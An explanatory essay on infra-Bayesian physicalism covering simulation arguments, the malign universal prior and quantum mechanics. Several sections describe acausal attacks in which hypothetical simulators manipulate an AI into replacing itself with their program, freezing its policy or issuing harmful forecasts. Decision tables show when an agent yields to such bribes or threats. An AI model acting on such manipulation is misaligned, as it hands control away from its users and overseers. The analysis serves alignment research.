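Two arguments might convince an agent that it is in a simulation. Bostrom's 2003 argument compares the number of simulated minds with the number of unsimulated ones. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano's argument depends on how many bits an agent needs to describe its place in the world, so a single simulation is enough.

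Infra-Bayesian physicalism greatly weakens Christiano's argument. It answers Bostrom's argument only when the simulated lives exactly repeat unsimulated ones. Otherwise, a physicalist agent may be even more willing than Bostrom to bet that it is simulated.

### Counting simulated minds

Bostrom argued that at least one of three things is true: almost all civilisations die out before they can simulate people like us, almost none of those that can do so do, or we are almost certainly simulated. Suppose a fraction f of civilisations reach that stage, and each then runs an average of N simulations of its own past. The simulated share of all such people is fN/(fN + 1). If one civilisation in a hundred gets that far and runs 100,000 simulations, fN is 1,000 and the share is 1,000/1,001. Bostrom then applies a principle of indifference, so that someone who can't tell whether they are simulated should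 be 99.9 per cent confident that they are.

Thomas points out in *Simulation expectation* that this is not yet an argument that we are simulated, since one of the other two possibilities might be true. Bostrom and Kulczycki corrected the reasoning in 2011, because the formula assumes that the civilisations that run simulations had early populations of typical size.

The physicalist's reply is clearest when the simulations are exact replays. Suppose a civilisation lives out its history and then simulates it 1,000 times without changing anything, so that the agent's program runs 1,001 times on the same history. Duplicate runs count once, so the replays do not change α. The agent may know that both original and simulated runs exist, but there is no further fact about which one it is. Its choice is the program's output and takes effect in all 1,001 runs.

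Kosoy told Filan that anyone who adopts the theory must accept that there is no difference between a thing and a simulation of it. Filan tested this by comparing a quantum world containing a computer that simulates a classical world with a classical world containing a computer that simulates a quantum one. Kosoy agreed that the agent's loss function hardly distinguishes between the two.

Chalmers defends a similar view in *The Simulation Hypothesis*. He holds that if we are in a simulation, the objects around us are real and we can still live good lives. But he also holds that we can't know we are not in a simulation, which assumes that there is a fact about whether we are in one. There is no such fact for a physicalist whose history runs both inside and outside a simulation.

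### Simulations full of new people

Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on exact replays. Simulators might generate new people who broadly resemble the simulators' ancestors but have different memories. The physicalist's reply then fails, because the agent's exact history may run only in a simulation or only outside one, and it makes sense to ask which.

Suppose the agent considers two hypotheses equally likely. Under the first, there is one civilisation and nobody runs simulations. Under the second, there is one unsimulated civilisation and 1,000 simulated ones of the same size, each with new people. Under both hypotheses, every person has the same tiny chance of living through the agent's exact history.

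A reasoner who keeps each hypothesis at 1/2 and applies Bostrom's indifference within the second gives being simulated a probability of 1/2 × 1,000/1,001, or just under 50 per cent. The physicalist bets more heavily. A hypothesis influences its choice in proportion to the chance that the agent's history runs at all, and there are 1,000 simulated chances for this to happen against two unsimulated ones, one under each hypothesis. It would therefore pay up to 1,000/1,002 of a pound, about 99.8p, for a ticket that immediately pays £1 in a simulation. (This assumes that the agent has no divergent copies to take into account.)

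This is the presumptuous philosopher again, with simulated civilisations in place of alien species, and the agent's indifference to duplicates again offers no protection.

The simulators can't save effort by starting the simulation this morning with invented memories, because a physicalist agent doesn't take such simulations into account when it decides what to do. But they could start it with memories copied from someone who actually lived through the events.

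### A hundred bits

Christiano's argument is about the Solomonoff prior, which halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit in its description. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, a forum post by a sceptic, traces the argument to a 2016 blog post. Xu (2020) expanded it with more arguments and examples in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*.

Kosoy's version, in the interview with Filan, begins with intelligent beings in another universe who want to take control of ours. They know that we are building a powerful AI, so they simulate that AI receiving exactly the observations it would receive here. They write the simulated observations somewhere easy to describe in their own physics, such as their equivalent of electron spins.

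A Cartesian agent has to add a bridge rule to either universe's physics. For our universe, the rule has to pick out one camera on one planet and specify how quantum fields become pixels. For the simulators' universe, it has to specify which spins to read. The following numbers are invented to show how the comparison works.

| | Laws of physics | Bridge rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary universe | 300 bits | 500 bits | 800 bits |
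| Simulators' universe | 290 bits | 410 bits | 700 bits |

The simulation hypothesis is 100 bits shorter, which makes it 2¹⁰⁰ (about 1.3 × 10³⁰) times as likely. More observations won't help the AI tell which hypothesis is true, because the simulators reproduce all of them, so both hypotheses predict them equally well.

Kosoy gives an intuitive reason for the simulators' advantage. The ordinary hypothesis doesn't explain why the agent is this computer and not some clump of dust in outer space. Under the simulation hypothesis, the explanation is that the simulators chose this computer because it was worth attacking.

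The danger comes when the simulation departs from reality. The simulators can make the AI expect something wonderful if it replaces itself with a program they designed, and something horrible if it doesn't. When the AI replaces itself and nothing wonderful happens, the simulation hypothesis has made a false prediction, but the AI that could have learned from this no longer exists. Filan suggested a variant in which the AI expects a catastrophe if it ever deviates from a certain policy, so it never does, and never finds out whether the catastrophe would have happened. Kosoy says an AI that only makes forecasts isn't safe either, because the simulators can choose a forecast that has irreversible consequences when people act on it.

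Kosoy and Appel call this an acausal attack, since the attackers never interact with our universe. The attack works even if they don't exist, as long as the AI takes the hypothesis seriously and can predict in some detail what such beings would want.

Many readers find this incredible, and Kosoy concedes that it sounds absurd at first. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* is by someone to whom the argument never made sense. The forum index *Malign prior arguments* shows how long the debate has lasted. In 2022 Charlie Steiner accepted that the prior is malign but thought it no big deal. In 2024 David Matolcsi presented the argument as a special case of a simpler one, and in 2025 Cole Wyeth announced a change of mind about it.

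### What is left without bridge rules

A physicalist agent looks for its own program instead of using a bridge rule, so it compares only the laws of physics. The simulators' laws are 10 bits shorter, so their advantage falls from 2¹⁰⁰ to 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

Even that assumes the agent's history is equally likely to run in both universes. If the simulators have many possible targets and are only a millionth as likely as the ordinary universe to run this history, the ordinary hypothesis is favored by about 1,000 to 1.

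Kosoy and Appel write that acausal attacks on physicalist agents remain possible, but that the malign hypotheses should no longer be overwhelmingly likely compared with the true one. They think this should allow "consensus" type algorithms to defend against the attacks. In general, an agent using such a defence acts only when the action is acceptable under all its serious hypotheses, and otherwise holds back or asks for help. Suppose it counts a hypothesis as serious if it has at least a millionth of the weight of the leading one. The ordinary universe is then included if its weight is 1,024 times smaller than the leading hypothesis's, but not if it is 2¹⁰⁰ times smaller.

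The size of the remaining advantage is uncertain without an exact simplicity prior. The simulators also have other ways to gain influence. Running more duplicates doesn't help them, but running many slightly different versions of our world makes it more likely that one matches the agent's history. They can also raise the stakes, since an unlikely hypothesis can still determine the agent's choice if enough depends on it.

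If the agent cared about physical objects, such as paperclips, instead of computations, simulation hypotheses would again benefit from shorter bridge rules. Simulators could write a description of our paperclips into their own electron spins, where a very short rule would be enough to locate it.

A Cartesian agent might escape the attack by discovering physicalism as one of its hypotheses about its observations. Kosoy told Filan that this fails for AIXI, because a physicalist hypothesis has to contain the agent's source code and AIXI's is infinitely long. It might work for an agent with access to a computer that can run a short version of its program. Kosoy has since warned that this could leave the agent worse off, because the hypothesis it adopts could itself be a physicalist agent whose goal is to be believed, and which may not share its host's aims.

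### Should it do what the simulators ask?

Simulators who want something from a physicalist agent have to give it a reason to comply. Kosoy and Appel don't work through such a case, but the rule the agent uses to combine its copies' outcomes determines what reason would work.

Suppose the agent's program runs once in the ordinary world and 1,000 times in identical simulations. All the runs have the same history so far, which includes good evidence that the simulators exist and of what they want. If the agent complies, it loses 5 in the ordinary run and gains 3 in each simulated run. If it refuses, it gets 0 in every run, but it then sees something different in the simulated runs than in the ordinary one. Either way, the agent therefore ends up with two distinct copies, one ordinary and one simulated.

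| Rule | Refuse | Comply | Comply, if there are two kinds of simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-off copy | 0 | **3** | **3** |
| Sum over distinct histories | **0** | −2 | **1** |
| Average over distinct histories | **0** | −1 | **1/3** |
| Average over all runs | 0 | **2.99** | **2.99** |

The last row shows what an agent would do if it counted every run as a separate observer, as Bostrom does, which a physicalist cannot do. Such an agent complies, because complying gives it an average of (1,000 × 3 − 5)/1,001, or about 2.99, and the loss in the ordinary run barely lowers that average. An agent that sums or averages over distinct histories refuses, because the thousand simulated runs count as one copy.

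The best-off-copy rule gives nearly the same result as counting copies, but for a different reason. An agent using this rule would comply even if there were only one simulation, because the ordinary copy's loss doesn't matter once another copy is doing better.

The other two rules offer only fragile protection. In the last column of the table, the simulators sort their 1,000 simulations into two groups, which see different colours on the wall after the decision but are otherwise treated alike. The agent now has three distinct copies. If it complies, two gain 3 and one loses 5, so the sum is 1 and the average is 1/3. Two simulations that the agent can tell apart are therefore enough to persuade it under either rule.

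Another weakness of an agent that sums value over distinct copies is that it can give in to get a second life. If the simulators let the simulated runs keep matching the ordinary one after a refusal, refusing leaves one distinct copy and complying leaves two. Suppose an ordinary life is worth 10. Refusing is then worth 10 and complying is worth 5 + 13 = 18, so the agent complies.

So far the agent has been sure that the simulators exist. Suppose instead that it gives them a probability q, and that complying in a universe without them still loses 5. An agent that uses the best-off-copy rule then complies when 3q > 5(1 − q), that is, when q > 5/8. An agent that sums or averages refuses at every q, as long as the simulations are all alike.

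Agents respond differently to threats. Suppose a simulated run gets 0 if it complies and loses 1,000 if it refuses, while the ordinary run still loses 5 by complying. An agent that sums will give in if it thinks the simulators are more than 0.5 per cent likely to exist, and one that averages will give in at about 1 per cent. An agent using the 2021 best-off-copy rule ignores the threat, because the ordinary copy still gets 0 after a refusal and no copy could get more by complying. If there is any chance that the simulators don't exist, this agent strictly prefers to refuse. It therefore resists threats but gives in to bribes, while agents that sum or average resist the simplest bribe but give in to threats they consider very unlikely.

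Kosoy and Appel write that an agent that runs simulations of itself should expect to experience them. Suppose the agent can spend 5 on a computer that simulates it in a pleasant room, where it gains 3. The best-off-copy rule gives it a reason to do this, since its best-off copy would then have 3 instead of 0. This is hard to accept as any familiar kind of selfishness.

### Simulations of what never happened

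Even simulators who mean no harm can cause problems for a selfish physicalist agent. Some environments contain a predictor that responds to what the agent would have done in a situation that never arose, and the predictor may have to simulate the agent in that situation to find out. Kosoy and Appel admit that a selfish agent can then incur the loss of an event that happened only in the simulation, so it no longer agrees with a Cartesian agent in the same environment.

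For example, suppose a predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it offers the agent £5. On tails, it makes no offer, but it simulates the agent seeing heads and pays the real agent £8 if the simulated one declines. A Cartesian agent that chooses its policy in advance declines, because the expected payoff is £4 for declining and £2.50 for taking the money.

The physicalist treats the simulated run as a copy like any other. If the simulation continues long enough for the copy to enjoy its £5, taking the money looks much better. The table gives the expected value of each policy in pounds, assuming that a life cut short counts as a gain of 0, the worst possible outcome here.

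| Rule | Simulation continues: take | Simulation continues: decline | Simulation stops: take | Simulation stops: decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartesian agent | 2.50 | **4** | 2.50 | **4** |
| Best-off copy | **5** | 4 | 2.50 | **4** |
| Sum | **5** | 4 | 2.50 | **4** |
| Average | **3.75** | 2 | **2.50** | 2 |

The last two columns show the first repair that Kosoy and Appel suggest. If the predictor switches off its simulations once it has its answer, the simulated copies have short lives and get the worst continuation. They are then never the best off, so the 2021 rule ignores them. Summing also gives the right answer here, but averaging doesn't, because on tails the simulated copy still counts for half of the average and reduces the £8 to £4. The repair depends on the predictor's behaviour, which the agent can't control.

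They also suggested giving the agent a loss function that counts only the copies in "baseline reality". Such an agent would decline the £5, and would also refuse the simulators in the earlier example, because only the ordinary run's loss of 5 would count. But a physicalist loss function depends on computations alone, so it can't refer directly to the copy made of real atoms. It could instead count the agent's program only when that program runs as part of a much larger one, such as one that computes the physics of the whole universe. This would exclude a predictor's quick simulation of one agent, but not a simulation of the entire universe. Kosoy and Appel classed such a loss function as non-selfish and left the details for later work.

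### Would two physicalists agree?

Kosoy sees the malign prior as a failure of the AI and its user to agree. In the story about the attackers, the AI becomes certain that it is in a simulation, but its user, who has seen the same evidence from a different position, has no reason to think so.

Bayesians are not supposed to disagree like this. Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* describes Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem that if honest, rational agents have the same prior, and their opinions on a topic are common knowledge between them, those opinions must be equal. It also shows that two such agents can reach approximate agreement in a conversation of reasonable length.

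Aumann's theorem doesn't apply if the agents start from different priors, and in effect Cartesian agents do, because each defines its prior over its own observations. In Kosoy's example, attackers would have good reason to simulate a person of enormous importance but not a milkmaid, so a simulation hypothesis that is short from one point of view may be long from the other. SSA causes a similar problem. *Agreement on anthropics* argues that the theorem should also cover evidence about one's own location, and shows that people who use SSA with different reference classes can't reach such agreement.

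Physicalists describe the universe impartially, so two of them could have the same prior over universes. Kosoy told Filan that both are also concerned with the same things, namely which programs run and what they output. Kosoy conjectured that one could prove a version of Aumann's agreement theorem for physicalists in the same universe. If so, an AI could never be confident that it was simulated while a user with the same evidence was confident that the AI wasn't.

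There is a good informal reason to expect something like this. Kosoy has pointed out that a simulation meant to fool the AI has to reproduce everything the AI can see, including its conversations with the user, so the simulators must also compute the user's replies. If they do this by running the user's program, the simulation hypothesis implies that the user is simulated too. Suppose the AI and the user both start by thinking the ordinary universe is ten times as likely as the simulators' universe, and both their histories run in each universe. The odds are then still 10 to 1 in favor of the ordinary universe for both of them.

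But the simulators might save computation by using an imitation of the user that types convincing replies without running the user's program. The AI's history would still run in both universes, so its odds would remain 10 to 1. The user's history would run only in the ordinary universe, so the simulation hypothesis would have no influence on the user. The AI and the user could then tell each other everything they knew and still bet differently. Kosoy has acknowledged a related difficulty, that a simulation might contain only a coarse version of the user. An agreement theorem would probably have to assume that the agents exist together under every hypothesis they take seriously, or that nobody can imitate a person convincingly without running that person's program.

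The conjecture was unproved when Kosoy described it to Filan in 2022, and in a later discussion Kosoy still only suspected that such a theorem exists. The 2025 revision does not include one.

The conjecture also depends on whether manifest facts are objective. Under the 2021 definitions, a program counts as running if the hypothesis fixes its output. Suppose an AI has proved what a certain person would do in a red room, but its user doesn't know. The AI's description of the universe then implies that the person's program runs on "red room", while the user's description may not. If both care about that person, they could evaluate the same universe differently even with the same loss function.

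Kosoy and Appel's partial answer is that the universe contains a record of what the AI has learned, but this helps only if the user knows what the AI has learned. They consider the issue important for alignment because an AI and its user should minimise the same loss, and because an AI should not believe a hypothesis that would be irrational for its user to believe.

The 2025 revision removes part of the difficulty, because a computationalist hypothesis directly describes which programs run. Two agents who consider the same hypothesis therefore can't disagree about what runs under it. But two agents who start from the same theory of physics can still disagree about which programs run under it if they use different mathematical knowledge to work this out.

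## Does quantum mechanics give the agent copies in other branches?

A physicalist agent may have divergent copies even if nobody simulates it. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, a measurement with two possible results produces both, each in its own branch of the universe with a successor of the observer. Under infra-Bayesian physicalism, the universe needs to run the agent in only some of these branches, and very unlikely results probably leave no copy. It is less clear whether an ordinary measurement leaves one copy or two.

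### How much should a branch count?

Quantum mechanics describes a system by a wavefunction, which gives each possible result of a measurement a number called an amplitude. Under the Born rule, the probability of a result is the square of the size of its amplitude. On the older Copenhagen interpretation, each measurement collapses the wavefunction to a single result, with the probability given by the Born rule.

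In the many-worlds interpretation, the wave function never collapses, so a measurement with two possible results leaves the agent with two successors, one for each result. If the Born probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, counting successors would still give each result a probability of 1/2. Experiments match the Born probabilities, so supporters of many-worlds have to explain why one successor should count nine times as much as the other.

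One proposal is to count computations instead of branches. According to *Decision Theory is a Red Herring for the Many Worlds Interpretation* (2008), if there are two identical computer brains and one different one, the probability of being one of the identical pair is 2/3. On this view, whether many-worlds is viable depends on whether a proper count of the computations in the wavefunction yields the Born rule. *The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics* (2007) leaves open whether it does, and suggests that physics may need many sets of hidden variables if it doesn't. A physicalist agent can't use this proposal, because the agent treats the two identical brains as one.

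### Every observable has a value

Kosoy told Filan about a different approach in 2022, when the proofs were still only sketches. In Kosoy's construction, the universe in effect measures every observable, meaning any quantity that one could measure, including those no physicist ever looks at. Each observable takes a definite value, with the probability given by the Born rule.

Quantum mechanics gives no joint probabilities for observables that can't be measured together, such as a particle's spin along two different axes. The construction leaves the correlations between such observables to Knightian uncertainty. If the spin has an even chance of being up or down on each axis, the two values might always match, never match, or match some of the time. The hypothesis allows all of these possibilities and assigns them no probabilities.

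A physical state is a list of values for all the observables. The agent is uncertain about its own policy, and the Born probabilities of those values depend on what it does. The bridge transform requires this connection between programs and physics to work out which runs of the agent occur.

Kosoy told Filan that the result is definitely not local in the sense used in Bell's theorem, which limits how independent separate events can be. But Kosoy thinks it is compatible with special relativity, unlike the de Broglie–Bohm interpretation, which adds definite particle positions to the wavefunction.

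### An agent with a memory tape

*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* works this out for a toy model. The agent consists of a policy and a memory tape, which starts blank. At each step:

1. The agent observes its environment and writes the result on the tape.
2. It looks up the action that its policy prescribes for the observations so far, and writes that down too.
3. The action changes the environment.

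The tape is a quantum system, and the agent and environment evolve together without collapse. If the environment is in a superposition of two results, the tape ends up in a superposition of two records. The model has finitely many actions, observations and steps, and the agent has at least two actions. Policies are deterministic, so any randomness must come from the environment.

The model divides the universe into an agent and an environment, which the full theory was meant to avoid. It also assumes that physics depends on the agent's policy, whereas a realistic hypothesis would explain how the agent came to exist. In the post, both are deliberate simplifications.

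### One measurement in detail

The post's smallest example is a qubit, a quantum system with two basic states, prepared so that each measurement result has a Born probability of 1/2. In the earlier notation, a red lamp lights up for one result and a green lamp for the other. The agent then raises its left or right hand. Suppose its policy is LL, so it raises its left hand either way.

If the only observable is what is written on the tape, the theory agrees with the Copenhagen interpretation. The tape reads "red, left" or "green, left", with probability 1/2 each. In the first case, the largest α is {LL, LR}, so the agent runs on red alone. In the second, it is {LL, RL}, so the agent runs on green alone. There is one copy in either case, and the probability that the universe doesn't run the agent on red is at most 1/2.

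But the physical state includes other observables. One of them asks whether the qubit and tape together are in a particular superposition that combines records of red with records of green. The answer depends on what the policy prescribes for red:

| Action on red | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Right | 0 | 1 |
| Overlap | 0 | 1/3 |

This case is like the lamp that revealed a program's output. The overlap adds up to 1/3, so the probability that the agent does not run on red is at most 1/3. Under the Copenhagen interpretation, the probability of not seeing red is 1/2. The two interpretations therefore disagree even about a single measurement.

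Other observables lower the limit further. The best one reduces it to 1 − √3/2, or about 0.134, and the post notes that this value is exact. By symmetry, the probability that the agent doesn't run on green has the same limit. Adding the two limits gives about 0.27, so the universe must run the agent on both results with a probability of at least 0.73. (The post uses a simpler argument to show that this probability is at least 1/2.)

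### In what sense does the Born rule hold?

The Born probabilities do not hold exactly in this example, but the post proves a looser connection. Let p be the Born probability of some set of complete histories, such as all those with more red results than green. The hypothesis allows a range of probabilities that the universe runs the agent on at least one of these histories. The top of the range is always 1, because the original bridge transform never rules out extra programs. The theorem shows that the bottom lies between p and √(p(2 − p)).

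| Born probability | Lowest probability of at least one run |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 to 0.995 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.87 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.44 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 to 0.14 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000001 to 0.0014 |

The limit p comes from considering only the tape. The other limit comes from comparing the agent's policy with one that acts differently on the histories in question. The two policies lead to quantum states that differ only in the part with total probability p, and no measurement can distinguish them by more than √(p(2 − p)).

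The theorem is most informative when p is close to 0 or 1. Suppose the agent measures a thousand such qubits. The Born probability of at least 600 results of one colour is about one in 3.7 billion, so the theory can allow a probability of one in 40,000 or lower that any copy sees such a lopsided record. In that sense, an agent that tests the Born rule by collecting statistics should expect to confirm it. The theorem is much less informative about a single toss.

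The post also compares decisions, using the best-off-copy rule. Suppose seeing red has a loss of 0 and seeing green has a loss of 1. The Copenhagen loss is 0.5. The physicalist's loss is 0.134, because it loses 1 only if no copy sees red. If the first result fixed the agent's loss for a hundred steps, the totals would be 50 and 13.4, so the two interpretations don't necessarily converge over time.

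The two interpretations agree in the long run if the agent can always recover from bad luck. The post assumes that each observation fully determines the state of the environment, and that the agent can eventually reach any state from any other. The lowest achievable loss per step is then nearly the same under both interpretations over many steps, and a policy that is near-optimal for one is also near-optimal for the other.

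### Does an ordinary measurement leave one copy?

Kosoy told Filan that the universe behaves as if it were "really lazy". The agent plans for the worst case, which under the monotonicity principle is the one where as few programs as possible run. The correlations between observables are free to vary, so in the worst case they are the ones that need the fewest computations while still giving each observable its Born probabilities.

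On this reading, an ordinary measurement has one result and leaves one copy of the agent. The extra branches in the wavefunction are just part of the calculation and contain no observers. Several copies appear only in experiments on the agent itself, as when it takes the place of Schrödinger's cat. Kosoy has since explained that such an experiment involves bringing branches with different memories back together, which would require erasing the conflicting memories. This might be easier with a mind running on a quantum computer.

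The qubit example doesn't fit this reading well. The agent makes one ordinary measurement and nobody experiments on the agent, yet the universe runs both copies at least 73 per cent of the time. The lazy universe can't run both less often, because it must also assign values to observables that combine the two records.

Decoherence by itself does not change the limit of 0.134. In decoherence, the air, the light and everything else nearby pick up a record of the result, which makes the branches practically impossible to recombine. But the model's observables can include the surroundings as well as the agent, and some of these observables still distinguish the two policies just as well as before.

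A larger choice of actions is more promising. The post suggests that the limit of many actions might recover both the exact Born probabilities and the single copy, but it doesn't prove this. More actions help because, in the bridge transform, the agent can avoid running on red only if α contains a policy that does something else on red, and each alternative action can account for a probability of at most 0.134. With k actions, the maximum probability of not running on red is therefore at most (k − 1) × 0.134. It can't reach the Copenhagen value of 1/2 with four actions, but it might with five or more.

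A robot or a person has far more than five possible actions, so Kosoy's reading may well be right for realistic agents, but for now it is a conjecture. In a later summary of the work, Kosoy is more cautious than in the interview, writing that copies in different branches can coexist but only some of the branches are run.

### Wigner's friend

The post also considers an experiment on an observer proposed by the physicist Eugene Wigner. A friend in a sealed laboratory measures a particle's spin, which is equally likely to be up or down, and presses one of two buttons. Wigner then measures the whole laboratory, including the friend.

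Suppose the friend presses button A whatever she sees. Under quantum mechanics without collapse, Wigner's measurement, which can come out plus or minus, will certainly come out plus. But if the friend thinks her own measurement collapsed the wavefunction, she expects plus and minus with probability 1/2 each. A similar calculation applies to button B.

To see how this affects her choice, let the loss depend only on what Wigner finds:

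| Button | Plus | Minus | Expected loss with collapse | Expected loss without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A friend who believes in collapse presses B, while a physicalist friend presses A. The post verifies that the physicalist makes the no-collapse choice in a problem of this kind. The theory therefore gives the physicalist friend and Wigner the same prediction, but it doesn't give her a single answer about which spin "she" saw.

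### Quantum immortality

If an observer has a successor for every result of a measurement, at least one successor will always survive a deadly quantum experiment. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* describes how supporters of many-worlds disagree about what the observer should expect. Some, such as Max Tegmark, hold that the observer should always expect to survive, because one can only be on a branch where one is alive. Others, including Sean Carroll, David Papineau and David Wallace, hold that the observer's prospects are the same as in a single universe governed by chance.

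Neither Kosoy and Appel nor the post on quantum mechanics discusses quantum immortality, but we can derive an answer from the post's theorem. Suppose a machine measures ten qubits while the agent sleeps. It wakes the agent if every result is red, and otherwise the agent dies. The Born probability of waking is 1/1,024, and the lowest probability that the universe runs the agent on waking is between 0.001 and 0.044. The agent must plan for at least a 95 per cent chance that no copy wakes, so the theory doesn't imply quantum immortality.

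The agent may still take more risks than someone who believes in collapse. Suppose waking with the prize has a loss of 0, death a loss of 10, and declining to take part a loss of 3. The last column assumes the agent uses the best-off-copy rule and has only two possible actions when it wakes.

| Qubits | Expected loss with collapse | Expected loss for the physicalist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.3 |
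| 2 | 7.5 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 9.99 | 9.6 |

This agent accepts the experiment with one qubit and refuses it with two. Someone certain of surviving would accept any number of qubits, and someone who believes in collapse would refuse even one. If having many actions restores the Born probabilities, the physicalist will refuse as well.

*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* also raises the question of whether surviving is evidence for many-worlds. If every branch is run, the universe is certain to run the agent waking up, whereas under a collapse hypothesis the probability is 1/1,024. If the agent wakes and the stakes are equal, the many-worlds hypothesis therefore has 1,024 times as much influence relative to the collapse hypothesis as their priors would suggest. A physicalist bystander who sees the agent wake shifts their odds by the same factor, because some copy of the bystander was certain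 to see this if every branch is run. The bystander's odds would not shift towards many-worlds if both hypotheses gave the bystander's own history its Born weight, but a physicalist doesn't use such weights.

Another feature of the toy model also counts against immortality. The universe can be more likely to run the agent on the early part of a history than on any of its continuations. The post loosely describes this as branches disappearing, and it apparently means that a copy can end without anything killing it.

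### Does the result survive the 2025 revision?

Kosoy's explanation depends on the monotonicity principle. Without it, an agent might dislike some of its possible copies, and its worst case could be a universe that runs them.

The conservative bridge transform may provide a replacement, because it keeps only the possibilities in which as few programs run as the hypothesis allows. Laziness would then be part of the agent's beliefs, whatever its loss function. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* refers readers to the quantum work for examples but doesn't redo its proofs, and Kosoy has said the results still need rechecking for the new version.

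The check is unlikely to be routine. To handle infinitely many observables, the post applies the original transform to each finite set of them and keeps only the contributions that pass every time. This works because a more detailed description can only narrow down the earlier answer. The conservative transform lacks this property. For the qubit, it implies that exactly one of the two results is run when the tape is the only observable, but adding the second observable implies that the two must sometimes both run. No full probability distribution satisfies both requirements, so the revised theory would need another way of combining the observables.

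The theorem about long-run decisions would need new work too, because its proof uses the loss of the best-off copy. An agent that sums or averages its copies' losses would also count the worse-off copies, and nobody has shown that its choices would approach those of an agent that believes in collapse.
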